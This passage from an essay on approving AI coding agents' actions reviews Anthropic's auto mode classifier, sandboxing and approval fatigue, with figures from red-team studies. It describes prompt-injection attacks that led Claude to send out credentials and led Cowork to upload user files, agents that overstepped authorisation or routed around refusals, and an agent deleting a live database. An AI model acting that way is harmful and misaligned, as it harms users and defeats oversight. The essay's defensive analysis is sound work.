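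The miss rate also fell on unseen attacks, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to the examples Apollo had shared. However, the 7% includes the shared examples. If the miss rate on unseen attacks also started at 12%, catching half of the attacks previously missed and missing 2% of those previously caught would leave it at nearly 8%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so these figures are not miss rates for ordinary work.

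A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack without it. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, only 0.09% of attempts against them succeeded on average. The effect of a check is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a fall of about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

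The attackers had tuned their scenarios against an older Claude model, not the ones under test. An attacker who adapts to the current model may do much better. According to Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger published an attack in late August that worked against auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

### Harm that the command does not reveal

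Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, responded to Anthropic's results on his blog the day after they appeared. He agreed that an automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worried more about prompt injection than about accidents, and asked for more independent confirmation that Anthropic had solved the injection problem. He gave the example of a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests, where the helper is malicious and uploads the user's data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop such an attack.

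Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a situation similar to Willison's example. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and the same command, and only the code inside the tool differs. For example, a command to clear out old build files may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command refers to.

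With auto mode, the agent caused harm in 62.7% of the hidden-harm tasks, compared with 71.6% when it ran with no approval. Auto mode also blocked four of the 102 matching harmless tasks (3.9%). On a broader set of 682 tasks, it reduced the harm rate from 19.7% to 14.8%, but the share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. Wu and colleagues were testing their own rival system, Caper, which first runs each command in a disposable environment and shows a model what changed. With Caper, the agent caused harm in 7.8% of the hidden-harm tasks, and one of the matching harmless tasks was blocked.

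The study used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so its figures do not measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. They are better evidence about the design, because a classifier that reads commands cannot tell two identical ones apart, and a stronger model couldn't either unless the agent had already shown it the code. The runs without approval also ran the agent in a simpler program than Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference between 19.7% and 14.8%.

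The classifier also performs poorly when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode within two weeks of its launch, using 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

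One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. On clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions. Undoing an edit through version control restores the file but does not necessarily reverse what another program did after reading the edited version.

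The other 160 actions did reach the classifier. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones, so it blocked about 30% of them, compared with 31.9% of the authorised ones. On these tasks, users could infer almost nothing from a block about whether the agent had overstepped. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version of the classifier, before the changes that followed Apollo's work.

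### How often it stops harmless work

Anthropic reports that 0.4% of harmless actions were blocked, based on 10,000 actions by its own employees, whose projects its engineers probably know best. If that low rate applies to each of the roughly 40 actions in a typical session, about 15% of sessions will contain at least one mistaken block.

Gusto, a customer that Anthropic quotes, found that the automatic check blocked at least one command in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false alarms alone could produce a figure that high. Finding out how many of the blocked commands were dangerous would require reading them.

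After a mistaken block, the agent usually retries once, looking for another way to do the job. Repeated blocks are a bigger problem because they give users a reason to loosen the check. After several blocks, Claude Code may offer to scan the project and draft a list of trusted systems for the classifier. This is sensible when the check has been stopping uploads to the company's own servers. But each addition to the list is a lasting permission, and the user accepts or discards the draft as a whole.

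### What an 11% miss rate adds up to

Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 dangerous commands in a year. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, auto mode would let through 11 and reviewers like the testers would let through 86. The attentive developer in the earlier invented example, who catches 80%, would let through 20. If the company's dangerous commands resemble the 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped, auto mode would let through 17, slightly fewer than the developer. If they come from vague requests like those Ji and colleagues wrote, it would let through 81. The number a company should expect depends far more on its work than on the headline figure.

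If a small team's agents attempt ten such commands over a few months, and the check has an 11% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%.

Auto mode may also increase the number of dangerous attempts, because agents run for longer without anyone watching. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for auto mode to let through as much harm as the testers did. That seems unlikely, since Anthropic reports that users who adopted auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans ship only about 25% more code changes. But if a developer reads her prompts and catches 80% of dangerous commands, an increase of about 80% in dangerous attempts would be enough to cancel auto mode's advantage over her.

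When Anthropic first described the design, it acknowledged that auto mode greatly improves on bypass mode but is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The automatic check therefore tightens the limit for people who would otherwise use bypass mode and loosens it for careful reviewers, so the case for making it the default depends on how many users are in each group.

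### The change of default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional research preview for Team customers, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. In August, Anthropic made it the default for individual and Team plans and stopped charging those customers for the extra computation. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Since then, Manual mode's prompts for shell commands have also gained an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so users can end the interruptions from the prompt itself.

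Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider at first kept Manual as their starting mode, to give their administrators time to review the change to auto mode. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists this arrangement. The current edition lists auto mode as the starting mode from version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual, as do unattended runs launched from scripts. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

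On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It noted that its published data apply only to Claude Code. Its testers were professionals working on code, while many users of the other apps will be approving actions on documents, email or websites. These users may be worse than the testers at spotting a dangerous action, which would favour the automatic check, but nobody has published the check's miss rate on that kind of work.

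Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers caught 17% of dangerous commands when they were freshest. Someone responsible for a live system may well do better, but none of these tests measured how much better.

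## How designers can anticipate the loosening

People will loosen a limit that gets in their way, and neither human approval nor an automatic check stops every dangerous command. Designers can plan for this by deciding in advance who may loosen a limit, making the limit less disruptive, and watching for signs that people are getting around it. The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from software companies and hospitals, and little of it measures harm directly.

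### Name who may change a limit, and on what evidence

Petraeus barred his officers from adding restrictions without his approval, which made clear who could tighten the limits. No one has that role for a developer's saved permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, while no product has a principled way to narrow it again. The paper links overly broad settings to an accident in July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database after its sandbox had given it write access to live systems during development work.

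*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division AWS, proposes using evidence to decide when to loosen limits. At first, a person decides every high-consequence action, and the organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the person's decisions consistently match the agent's recommendations for one kind of operation, the organisation starts reviewing those operations only afterwards, and may later stop reviewing them. It requires approval again if the record worsens.

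Agreement between agent and reviewer counts as evidence only if the reviewer was paying attention, and a log of approvals doesn't record that. Outcomes are more reliable evidence, but it takes many operations to rule out rare disasters. With 95% confidence, 300 operations without harm rule out only a harm rate above 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A team can therefore loosen a limit on formatting files after a few weeks of good results, but it needs tests with planted failures before loosening a limit on deletions from a live database.

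An owner also has to answer quickly, because developers will work around a setting if their request to change it waits a week. Saved permissions could expire by default, but if 20 developers each have 15 rules that lapse every month, together they will face 300 renewal requests a month and will probably approve them by reflex. Deleting only the rules that nobody has used for a month tightens the limit without creating renewal requests.

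### Put limits where they cost no attention

In a sandbox, an agent needs a person's approval only when a command tries to cross the sandbox's boundary. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The boundary also covers every program that a command starts, which a rule that matches the text of commands cannot do.

In the earlier invented example, a developer sees 60 prompts a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. If the sandbox cuts prompts by 84%, about ten a day remain, which would tire the developer less. If every harmful command still causes a prompt, one in 1,600 of the remaining prompts is harmful, and reading each one properly becomes worthwhile once the potential loss exceeds about $1,700 instead of $10,400. But some harmful commands, such as deleting the project's own source code, stay inside the sandbox's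 boundary and no longer cause a prompt.

Anthropic's 84% figure comes from its own employees, and the company doesn't report the number of sessions or the amount of harm before and after sandboxing. The figure is good evidence that a sandbox removes interruptions, but it doesn't measure how much damage a sandbox prevents.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise from February 2026 that provides a better argument for such limits. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the user wanted the action would not have caught the problem, because the user had typed the instruction. Blocking unknown addresses or keeping the credentials out of reach would have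 stopped the theft regardless of anyone's intent.

These limits can also be wider than they look. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, was allowed to reach Anthropic's servers because it needs them to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through that approved domain. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain also allows everything that can be done through it. It now allows only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

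Isolation also causes practical problems. Early versions of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox does not run directly on Windows, so developers there need a Linux layer. If the layer is a nuisance to install, some will work without the sandbox.

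### Ask fewer questions of more consequence

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) simulates different policies for when an agent should ask for approval. In each session a simulated user worked through ten tasks, and every prompt made him more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the agent asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees.

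Of the 31 percentage points of successful attacks under the selective policy, 25 came from actions the policy allowed without asking the user, and six from attacks the user approved. Asking less often therefore moved the risk from careless approvals to actions the user was never asked about. A designer would next try to reduce the 25 points with limits that don't need the user's attention, such as a block on sending email outside the company.

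The simulation had no human participants. The researchers assumed how fast users tire, and the ranking of the policies changes when they vary that assumption. The results support the claim that fewer prompts help if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter, but they don't show whether the difference between 31% and 35% would be a real improvement in an office.

Hospitals have more experience with pruning, because prescribing software warns doctors so often that they stop reading the warnings. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital where doctors rated 35 types of alert. They most disliked one saying that pharmacists would no longer check prescriptions after a certain time. Another, which required no action, told them only that a drug was powerful. The patient safety and medical information departments then removed that alert and one about multiple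 prescriptions, because they judged that doing so posed little risk.

The doctors identified the nuisance alerts, but people responsible for safety chose which to remove, and they kept the one doctors disliked most. A software team could divide the work the same way. However, the survey measured annoyance, which doesn't show whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

Other hospital data suggest that pruning could remove many alerts, but that people may still override many of those that remain. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions in a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. A single pairing of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the alerts, so fixing one rule could have removed up to half. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that clinicians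 at practices linked to two Harvard hospitals accepted only 40% of 24,849 alerts, even though the practices had already screened out unimportant warnings.

For agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends allowing reads without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It recommends using fixed rules to assign the risk level, because an attacker's text could persuade a language model that a dangerous request is minor. Fixed rules are harder to fool, but a single rule for all deletions would treat a temporary file the same as a customer's records, so someone has to write rules that distinguish them.

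### Amazon's reasons for preferring automated policy

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has argued against relying on people to approve each action. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his reasons from an interview with The Register. One is fatigue. Reviewers do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency-room nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency.

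His other reason concerns the agents. An agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, even with no attacker involved. If someone refuses permission without explaining why, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine said that Amazon got "dramatically better results" by telling the agent why it may not act, for instance because deletion would disrupt a live service. Designers can add a reason to every refusal with little effort, though a reason only influences the agent and doesn't enforce the limit.

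Amazon's alternative has three layers. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and the system generates narrower permissions for each task. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that since March 2026 Amazon's platform for running agents has had a policy feature that checks each action from outside the agent's code. This lets security staff audit the rules without studying the agent. Logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee, who remains responsible for having deployed it.

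Brandwine spoke from experience and gave no measurements, and Amazon sells the platform. AWS still recommends that a person make the final decision on high-consequence operations, and its security advice for coding agents includes human approval before code changes reach protected branches. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents, though it attributed only one incident directly to AI tools. Amazon's practice suggests having people review a few finished changes and applying rules to the many small actions.

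Wang and colleagues object that no model can replace people as judges of an ambiguous request, because only people know what they want. They note that 15 of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent runs. That shows what companies have chosen to ship, but the researchers themselves conclude that approval in its present form turns users into "OK-button machines". Their argument is stronger for questions about intent, which a designer should keep asking people, than for questions about whether a command is dangerous. Clubic also notes that the EU's AI Act requires demonstrable human oversight of high-risk systems, whatever the pace of the work, so some organisations will not be free to copy Amazon.

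### Show effects, and make them reversible

People can judge a request only if they can see what it will do. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a report to the user's boss and secretly blind-copies an attacker. When the agent describes the email to the user, it leaves out the blind copy. They propose having trusted software build the approval card from the actual email, so that both recipients appear in the card's title.

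They showed both versions of 23 attacks to 15 language models acting as reviewers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. All 15 approved the email with the hidden copy when they saw the description but refused it when they saw the card. The card also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. Excluding those cases, they refused about 2%.

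These reviewers were models, which read everything on the card. When the simulated user believed whatever the agent wrote, 54% of the attacks succeeded with or without the card, as long as the card included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. A designer should therefore hide the agent's account of its action, or at least put it behind a click. Adding more detail is also risky, since participants told Salerno and colleagues that information overload was one reason they gave up reviewing.

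For coding agents, a card that shows the exact command, such as `python3 setup.py`, may still not reveal what the command will do. The software has to run the command somewhere safe and then show what changed. Caper, an experimental system that runs commands in a disposable environment, shows the changes to a model. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, shows them to the user as well. It keeps all the agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it saves snapshots so that the agent can undo its mistakes.

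In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, but it stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject it. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks with or without YoloFS, and needed fewer interventions with it. These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed the 11 destructive tasks themselves, so the same success rate shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

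Making actions reversible would help with most of the damage in their collection of public reports. Among the cases of confirmed harm or demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting and 39% involved deletion, which a holding area can catch. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets, which nobody can undo. Users could not fully recover in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

Letting an agent act without approval for each step makes the review at the end larger. A user who once approved 40 small actions may now face 40 changed files at once, and may accept them all as quickly as she used to click through the approvals. If she notices a problem the next morning, she can still undo the changes, provided the system keeps its snapshots after she accepts them.

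### Make exceptions easy to use and certain to be reviewed

According to the *New York Times*, the quickest route to a strike at Talon Anvil also drew the least scrutiny. Designers can avoid this combination by letting people use an exception immediately and having someone outside their team review it afterwards. This doesn't delay people in a real emergency, and it gives others less reason to claim one just to avoid a check.

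The teaching hospital's pharmacists worked roughly this way, checking prescriptions after doctors had overridden an alert. They made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and the doctors accepted 79.2% of those, so about one review in 40 led to accepted advice. This low yield suggests that most overrides were reasonable, but a reviewer who sees about 30 harmless cases for each one that needs comment may tire just as the doctors did.

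Sampling reduces that burden. If a reviewer checks a random 10% of exceptions, someone who misuses an exception 20 times in a month has an 88% chance of having at least one misuse checked. A single misuse has only a 10% chance, so the reviewer should check every exception that could cause serious harm. Reviewers can also concentrate on heavy users. The study of the Harvard-linked practices examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and found that, even in this group, 68.2% of the 496 overrides were appropriate.

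An exception that covers future cases needs tighter limits, because nobody will review each use beforehand. AWS advises limiting each standing permission to a specific command, type of argument or resource, keeping it revocable, and never approving a whole class of operations without conditions. In the approval system that Kodathala and colleagues built, a user can tick "allow similar", but the permission expires and never extends to a new recipient or file path.

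Even this careful design helped some simulated users and hurt others. The test was an attack that tried to extend a permission to a new recipient. For users who read the main details of each card, the option of a standing permission cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero, because they had fewer chances to overlook a changed recipient. For careless users it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one tick also approved everything that followed. A company whose staff approve by reflex should therefore set standing permissions centrally instead of offering them in the prompt.

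### Track early signs

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous than its settings indicate. It recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends testing reviewers with proposals that contain an important error, with the software set to block the action whatever they decide.

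A high rate of exceptions can mean that people are abusing the exception or that the ordinary rule is bad. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 hospital studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%, while the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Changes from a known starting point are more informative than a single rate, particularly when several signs change together.

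In a hypothetical example, a team of 20 developers runs 200 agent sessions a week and sees about 3,000 permission prompts. Their engineering lead is responsible for the limits. She records a month of ordinary use as a baseline, sets the triggers in advance, and tells the team what she is measuring.

| Sign | Baseline | Trigger for review | Decision it would prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rerun outside the sandbox | 4% | 8% for two weeks | Find the tool behind most reruns and adjust the sandbox for it |
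| Prompts approved | 95% | 98% | Plant test prompts before changing anything |
| Median time to answer a prompt | 6 seconds | 3 seconds | Stop asking about routine commands that the sandbox already contains |
| Developers with a rule that allows any command or any script | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Replace these with narrow rules that lapse when unused |
| Sessions started in bypass mode outside a container | 4 of 200 | 10 of 200 | Supply a ready-made container, then lock bypass mode elsewhere |

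The triggers should be far enough from the baseline that chance seldom sets them off. If each session independently has a 2% chance of starting in bypass mode, ten or more sessions will do so in fewer than one week in 100. Sessions aren't independent, because one developer could start all ten, so the lead also counts the developers involved.

Suppose that in the third month reruns reach 9%, the approval rate reaches 98% and the median answer takes two seconds, while the other signs stay level. The lead finds that seven in ten reruns come from one test program that needs a folder outside the project. She adds the folder to the sandbox, which should bring reruns down to about 3%. This small change, recorded with its date, formally revises a limit that the team was already getting around.

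To test the approval prompts, she plants 40 dangerous ones over two weeks, two for each developer. In the first month the team refused 20 of 40, and now it refuses six. The fall is too large to be chance, so she replaces the prompts for routine work with an automatic check, while people keep approving deployments and changes to shared code. If the team had refused 19, she would have concluded that the developers were still reading the prompts and the agent was making fewer bad proposals, and she would have left the prompts alone.

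The approval rate can also mislead by falling when developers review fewer commands. At baseline, developers refuse 150 of 3,000 prompts. If they then save broad rules that remove 2,000 routine prompts, they may still refuse 150 of the remaining 1,000, and the approval rate falls from 95% to 85%. The team appears more careful, but two-thirds of the commands it used to review now run without review. The lead therefore needs to see the number of prompts and the breadth of the rules along with the approval rate.

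A military headquarters could monitor a strike cell in the same way, by tracking the share of strikes the cell labels self-defence, their distance from friendly troops and how long the cell watched each target before firing. A rise in the share of self-defence strikes during a major battle might be innocent, but headquarters would have reason to read the files if the cell had watched a growing share of its targets for hours.

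### Three objections

Formally adopting a looser limit may only ratify the erosion of the old one, depending on what the new limit replaces. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 dangerous commands. Forty come up in bypass mode, where nobody stops any. Another 40 go to developers who approve by reflex and catch 14% of them, and 20 go to careful readers who catch 80%. The company stops about 22, though it would stop 80 if everyone read carefully. An automatic check that stops 50 is looser than the written rule but stricter than current practice. The company should judge it against the 80 only if it has a realistic way of getting everyone to read carefully again.

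The objection applies more strongly to the reasons a company gives for loosening a limit. If people learn that ignoring a limit gets it removed, they will ignore the next one. When most users have abandoned a check, the check has failed, but that doesn't show that its replacement is safe. The NASA engineers whom Vaughan studied accepted damaged seals because earlier flights had survived them. A designer should be able to defend the new limit with tests on dangerous cases, without citing how many people broke the old one.

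Some limits should stay strict even though they slow work down. AWS expects certain boundaries to be permanent, however well an agent performs, because the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable. A slow approval step may create little pressure to loosen a limit if people rarely need it. If deleting a live database takes two people 15 minutes each and happens twice a month, the rule takes up one hour of a team's time a month, far less than thousands of three-second prompts would. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Anthropic that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Anthropic argues that administrators should set absolute boundaries for non-technical users wherever judging an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks.

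The last objection is that monitoring may lead developers to hide exceptions. If the lead ranks developers by how often they use bypass mode, some will run the agent on their own laptops, and the count will fall while the risk grows. Using the counts to repair limits rather than to grade people weakens that incentive but does not remove it. She can also compare logged sessions with the amount of agent-written code, since developers do not control both records. If the amount of code keeps rising while logged sessions fall, some of the work has moved out of sight. Isolation makes monitoring harder, because a sealed environment that contains the agent may also keep out the software that watches it. Whoever builds one has to send its logs to storage outside it that neither the agent nor its user can edit.
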